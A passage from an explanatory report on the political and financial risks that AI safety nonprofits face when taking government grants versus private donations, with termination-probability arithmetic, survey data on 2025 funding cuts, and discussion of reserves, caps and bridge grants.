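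The argument against rewording a proposal to fit new priorities is that the proposal also commits the team to particular work. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded defence against attackers, whereas its open-source security programme is largely about that. A team that moved to the security programme would have to change its research question as well as its vocabulary. It would hire security specialists, report progress on security and build its next application on those results. After two or three grants, it might have little time left for the problem it was founded to study.

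Relabeling research to fit new priorities also carries risks. In 2025, NSF used the diversity statements it had once encouraged to help pick grants to cancel. A later administration could just as easily target proposals filled with phrases about American technological dominance. If donors and colleagues read the proposal, a nonprofit that described its work to them as safety will also have to explain why it described the same work to NSF as national competitiveness.

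Applicants can avoid some of this by describing the technical problem in plain, nonpartisan terms. "Methods to detect when an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend" would have suited the 2023 call and also fits the Action Plan's aims for AI control.

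## How large is the political risk for a safety nonprofit, and what reduces it?

The political risk is small for AI safety nonprofits as a group, because governments supply only a few percent of the field's grant money. It can be serious for a single organisation that pays a research team from one federal award. Private money is also risky, because a few donors provide most of it and some private funders have stopped giving with little warning. The most useful protections are a reserve and a core staff paid from other income, and private donors have to pay for both.

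### How much of the money is public

Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, lists the field's main private funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Their figures add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion planned for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of the 2025 total. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice when it passes from one funder to another, and the $1 billion that Coefficient plans to give in 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks.

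By comparison, Britain's Alignment Project awarded £27 million (about $36 million), some of it from OpenAI and other private backers. Even if all of it had been public money paid out in one year, it would have equalled about 6% of private giving in 2025 and 2% of the amount planned for 2026.

Including defence research and ordinary university grants would raise the public share, but the size of the increase depends on what counts as safety research. For example, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, written in 2023, puts academic funding for the field anywhere between $220,000 and $64 million a year, with a best guess of about $1 million before NSF opened its safety programme.

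Tax filings give only limited evidence of how much an individual nonprofit relies on government money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took in $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from contributions, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. FAR.AI, which studies how advanced AI systems fail, took in $24.3 million that year, 95.7% of it from contributions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*. The American tax form counts government grants as contributions, so either figure could include public money.

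FAR.AI's fundraising suggests that little of its funding comes from government. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a fund backed by AI companies, and a research centre at Georgetown University. None of them is a government agency. For larger federal grantees, audits are a better check, and ProPublica also links to the audits of nonprofits that spent $750,000 or more of federal grant money in a year.

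### What the 2025 cuts did to other nonprofits

The best evidence on how sudden cuts affect nonprofits comes from organisations that depend on government far more than AI safety groups do. Researchers at two universities and the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,737 US nonprofits between April and June 2025. Faulk and Kim reported in *1 in 3 US nonprofits that serve communities lost government funding* that 21% had lost a government grant or contract, 27% had faced a delay or freeze, and 6% had received an order to stop work. Some had experienced more than one of these. Government money made up 42% of the affected organisations' income, compared with about 20% for most nonprofits.

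The survey left out universities, hospitals and very small nonprofits, and many respondents ran services such as food banks and job training, so it can't show how often an AI research group would lose a grant. It is better evidence of how quickly a loss leads to layoffs. Levey's *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown* dates the first notices to late January, and by the time of the survey 29% of the affected organisations had already cut staff. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that 15% were planning layoffs, though the two groups may overlap.

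The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises foundations, surveyed nonprofit leaders in February 2026 and received 380 replies, a response rate of 43%. *State of Nonprofits 2026* (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau, 2026) reports that 36% had lost some federal funding since January 2025, 34% had lost some state or local funding, and 44% had lost foundation funding. The sample makes foundation losses look somewhat more common relative to federal losses, because the centre drew it from nonprofits that receive foundation grants, some of which had no federal money to lose.

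Many more nonprofits expected funding cuts than had already suffered them. Smart Cities Dive reported that 84% of respondents to a 2025 Nonprofit Finance Fund survey expected future cuts.

Government cuts also make private money harder to get. Almost 60% of the leaders in the 2026 survey said foundation grants had become harder to win. One leader, whose organisation had never taken federal money, said groups that used to rely on it were now approaching the same donors. The George Mason University Nonprofit Center's *Nonprofit Trends and Impacts Study* describes the same problem among nonprofits without government funding. The main private funders of AI safety groups, however, planned to give far more in 2026 than in 2025.

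### What a three-year grant is worth

Suppose an AI safety nonprofit wins a government grant that pays $600,000 a year for three years. Let h be the chance that the government terminates the grant before each payment, and assume that a terminated grant never comes back. The nonprofit receives the first payment with probability 1 − h, the second with probability (1 − h)², and the third with probability (1 − h)³. Its expected receipts are therefore:

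600,000 × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³]

The government has promised $1.8 million. The grant is worth about $1.63 million on average at h = 5% and about $1.31 million at h = 15%.

| Payments received | Total | Chance if h = 5% | Chance if h = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| One | $600,000 | 4.8% | 12.8% |
| Two | $1.2 million | 4.5% | 10.8% |
| Three | $1.8 million | 85.7% | 61.4% |

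The average is a poor guide to planning because the nonprofit will never receive it. METR paid several of its technical staff between $180,000 and $245,000 in 2024, so $600,000 a year might employ two or three researchers after rent and payroll taxes. At h = 15%, a cautious manager might budget for the average and hire 73% of the team. That team would be too small to do the promised work if the grant survived, and the nonprofit would still be unable to pay everyone if the government terminated the grant early.

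The loss also lasts longer than the gap in funding. A researcher who leaves after a grant is terminated may have another job by the time a court restores the grant, if one ever does. The manager therefore needs a plan for early termination as well as one for the full grant period.

NSF terminated roughly 5% of its active awards in spring 2025, so an h of 5% describes an average award in a very bad year. In most years h would be lower, but it is likely to jump after a change of government. Suppose h is 20% before one payment and 1% before each of the others. The chance of receiving all three payments is 78% regardless of which one has the 20% risk. But the expected receipts are $1.43 million if that risk comes before the first payment and $1.65 million if it comes before the last. All else being equal, it is therefore better for a nonprofit to win a grant just after an election than just before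 one.

A project's subject and host institution can raise h well above the average. Suppose a project on robust AI has a 3% risk because of its subject, and its university's dispute with the White House adds a separate 10% risk. The project survives only if it avoids both, so h is 1 − (0.97 × 0.90), or about 13%. Choosing another university would reduce h much more than rewriting the proposal. Changing the host would do little to reduce h for a project on misinformation at a university that is not in any dispute.

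### Why a second federal award gives limited protection

A nonprofit might try to spread its risk by holding one award from NSF and another from the Energy Department. If each award had a 15% chance of termination in a given year and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both that year would be 2.25% (15% × 15%).

But both agencies answer to the same President. Suppose instead that the White House has a 10% chance of turning against AI safety research, and that each award then has a 90% chance of termination. If the White House doesn't turn against it, each award's chance of termination is about 6.7%. The overall risk to each award is still 15%, but the chance of losing both is now 8.5%, nearly four times as high. The expected income is the same in both cases, so a budget based on averages would not reflect the added risk.

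The 2025 cuts followed the second pattern, with agencies across the government acting on the same presidential orders. State grants reduce the risk only partly, because on average more than a third of state government revenue comes from the federal government, as Levey notes.

### How private money fails

The worst loss of private funding in AI safety came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had launched the FTX Future Fund that February. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. That was more than a quarter of what the four main funders together gave that year, although the estimate may include grants that the fund never paid.

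Press reports sometimes give a much larger figure. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of this was for Anthropic, the AI company. The sum for nonprofits was nearer $30 million.

FTX's grantees also worried about money they had already received. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company try to reclaim payments it made in the 90 days before it filed. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients to return its payments, though it did not specifically mention the Future Fund. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that none of the fund's grantees had yet received a formal demand. NSF's terminations were less severe in this respect, because grantees did not normally have to return money they had properly spent.

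Private funders more often disappoint grantees by changing their plans. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. A smaller fund replaced it. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that this money had materialised. The Future of Life Institute paused its PhD fellowship in 2026 while it reassessed the programme.

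Private funders can also stop funding people for what they say. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements, and its donors did not pay the remainder. The free speech argument that worked for researchers at the University of California would not help in such a case, because the First Amendment does not restrict private donors.

Two private funders may depend on the same source of money, as two federal agencies do. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of Coefficient's two main donors and also paid for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the other $34 million. Both men also support Lightcone Commons, a newer fund. A nonprofit with grants from all three could still depend on two people. The nonprofit can look up a funder's backers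 in Manifund's database, which *Announcing Trace* says covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, some of it estimated.

### Caps and reserves

FAR.AI caps revenue from companies that develop AI at 10% of its annual total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. A nonprofit could apply the same rule to government money. The cap should cover each government as a whole, not each agency, because a nonprofit could lose awards from several agencies at once.

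A cap on the share of income from government restricts small organisations the most. Under a 10% limit, a nonprofit needs an annual income of $6 million before it can accept $600,000 a year. METR could have done so in 2024, but a new group with five employees could not. Under a 25% limit, the nonprofit needs an income of $2.4 million. Losing government funding can also do more harm than its share of income suggests. One leader in the 2026 survey lost state funding worth about a third of the budget and laid off half the staff, perhaps because salaries were easier to cut than other costs.

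A reserve gives a nonprofit time to find another funder. Covering six months of the example grant would take $300,000. Some private funders decide much faster. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, takes about four weeks to decide on seed grants of up to $200,000. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, aims for six to eight weeks. But SFF took more than five months in 2026 from closing applications to publishing its recommendations, so six months is a sensible minimum.

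The nonprofit has a 39% chance of needing this reserve within three years if h = 15%, and a 14% chance if h = 5%. The $300,000 can't fund research while it is held in reserve. It also has to come from private donors, who end up insuring the nonprofit against a government decision.

Reserves are also easy to overestimate from public accounts. METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, about eight months of its spending that year. Donors may have restricted some of that money to particular projects, in which case METR could not freely use that portion to replace a lost grant.

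### Foreign funders and bridge grants

Funders in different countries protect a nonprofit better than two agencies of one government, since an American president can't cancel a British grant. A nonprofit can already combine UK AISI's money with private funds in Europe. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund in Berlin that accepts applicants from anywhere. The disadvantages of combining funders across countries are different reporting rules, exchange-rate losses and sometimes the cost of a second legal entity.

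The Alignment Project pools money from international backers, but each grantee has one agreement with one British institute, so the grantees' funding is less diversified than the list of backers suggests. OMB's proposed rule would let agencies award research grants only to organisations formed under American law, unless a statute allowed otherwise or there was a compelling national interest, according to McGuireWoods (2026). A British nonprofit could then find it hard to add American public money to its British grants.

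Foundations can provide bridge grants, which keep a team together while it looks for longer-term support. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*). It recommended $753,162 to help affected individuals change careers, and listed its support for organisations separately.

More recent examples are small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists a $100,000 bridge grant to Lyptus Research in April 2026, which would replace the example grant for two months. A nonprofit also can't count on such help unless a foundation has promised it in advance. If a government cut off 20 AI safety groups in the same week, they would all approach the same few foundations.

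A foundation with Coefficient's budget could afford to make that promise, covering six months of costs for any grantee whose government award ended for political reasons. Because the foundation would pay only after such a termination, at h = 15% the promise would cost about $116,000 on average for the example nonprofit over three years, compared with $300,000 for a reserve of its own. The foundation would have to keep enough money available to pay many claims at once. It would also need a clear test for whether a termination was political, since agencies rarely explain their reasons.

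### Subawards, milestones and wording

Nonprofits can join some programmes only by working with a university. AI Forge, run by NSF and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with help from the American AI institute, funds university-led research on interpretability, control and robustness. Its current round offers about $1.5 million for one year. Only US universities can apply, though a nonprofit could take part as a partner if the round's rules allow it. Because the awards last a year, termination matters less than whether the university can win another award.

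A small group with a subaward from a university is exposed to the university's political disputes, but the university's large legal department may also protect it, which partly offsets that risk. OMB's draft would also extend some new conditions to subrecipients, including a requirement to use E-Verify, the government's system for checking that employees are allowed to work in the United States.

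Private grants can also pass through vulnerable intermediaries. AI companies and charities set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, but in June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund directly.

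A milestone contract pays a nonprofit each time it delivers an agreed piece of work. If the example nonprofit received $150,000 every three months, a sudden termination could leave it unpaid for at most about one quarter's work, but the contract would not protect its income from the remaining quarters. Frequent milestones suit software testing better than open-ended research, where a failed experiment may be useful without being the result the contract requires.

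The buyer of a piece of work may also want to control whether it is published. FAR.AI says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, and that it withholds findings only to prevent clear safety harms. Losing the right to publish could harm a nonprofit that exists to warn people about dangerous AI more than losing the money would.

Neutral wording is the easiest protection to adopt, but one of the weakest. In the 2026 survey, 48% of nonprofit leaders reported pressure to change how they publicly described their work. A plain technical description may help a proposal through a keyword search, but it does not protect against terminations aimed at a whole institution, such as those that ended a quantum optics grant at Harvard.

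### The case for declining public money

Some organisations avoid the political risk of government funding by taking none. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses money from governments, major AI companies and their employees, and political parties active in AI policy. It still expected to mobilise about $100 million in 2026. In the American survey, 34% of nonprofit leaders were considering relying less on government funding, and 19% less on foundations.

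Private funders plan to give more than $1 billion a year, so a good safety project may not need a government grant. Declining one also avoids award terms that apply to the nonprofit's other programmes. This matters most to a group that criticises government AI policy, because even a small grant gives officials some leverage over it. Government funding might also make its criticism less credible to readers who expect grantees to hold back criticism of their funders.

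The weakness of this argument is that private funding depends on few people. Suppose a nonprofit gets all its income from one foundation, which has a 5% chance each year of ending its support. If the nonprofit replaced half of that income with a government grant that had a 15% chance of termination, and the two risks were independent, its chance of losing everything in a year would fall from 5% to 0.75%. Its chance of losing at least half would rise from 5% to about 19%. A nonprofit that can survive on half its income might reasonably accept that trade, even though the government is less reliable than the foundation.

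### The case for taking it

Government is also the only funder that could support safety research on a much larger scale for decades. US government grants to nonprofits of all kinds total at least $240 billion a year, more than double all foundation giving, according to Axios' *Nonprofits say they are in a crisis* (2026). AI safety currently gets more money from foundations than from government. But if NSF spent 5% of its $8.75 billion budget on AI safety, it would provide about $440 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient gave in 2025. Researchers who refuse public money on principle would have little part in building such a programme.

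Supporters also value the legitimacy that a public grant brings. Outside experts have usually reviewed the proposal, and a government has judged the problem worth taxpayers' money. This can help a young organisation recruit academics or get a hearing from officials. The benefit is hard to measure, and it is greater for technical research than for advocacy. It is also less clear when the grant comes from a pooled fund. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a problem for a nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies.

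An established technical group with several million dollars of private income can probably accept the risk of the $600,000 grant. Before signing, it should decide how long it would keep paying the researchers if the grant stopped, and tell them. A new organisation that would need the same grant to hire its first team should find private money for its core staff before accepting it.
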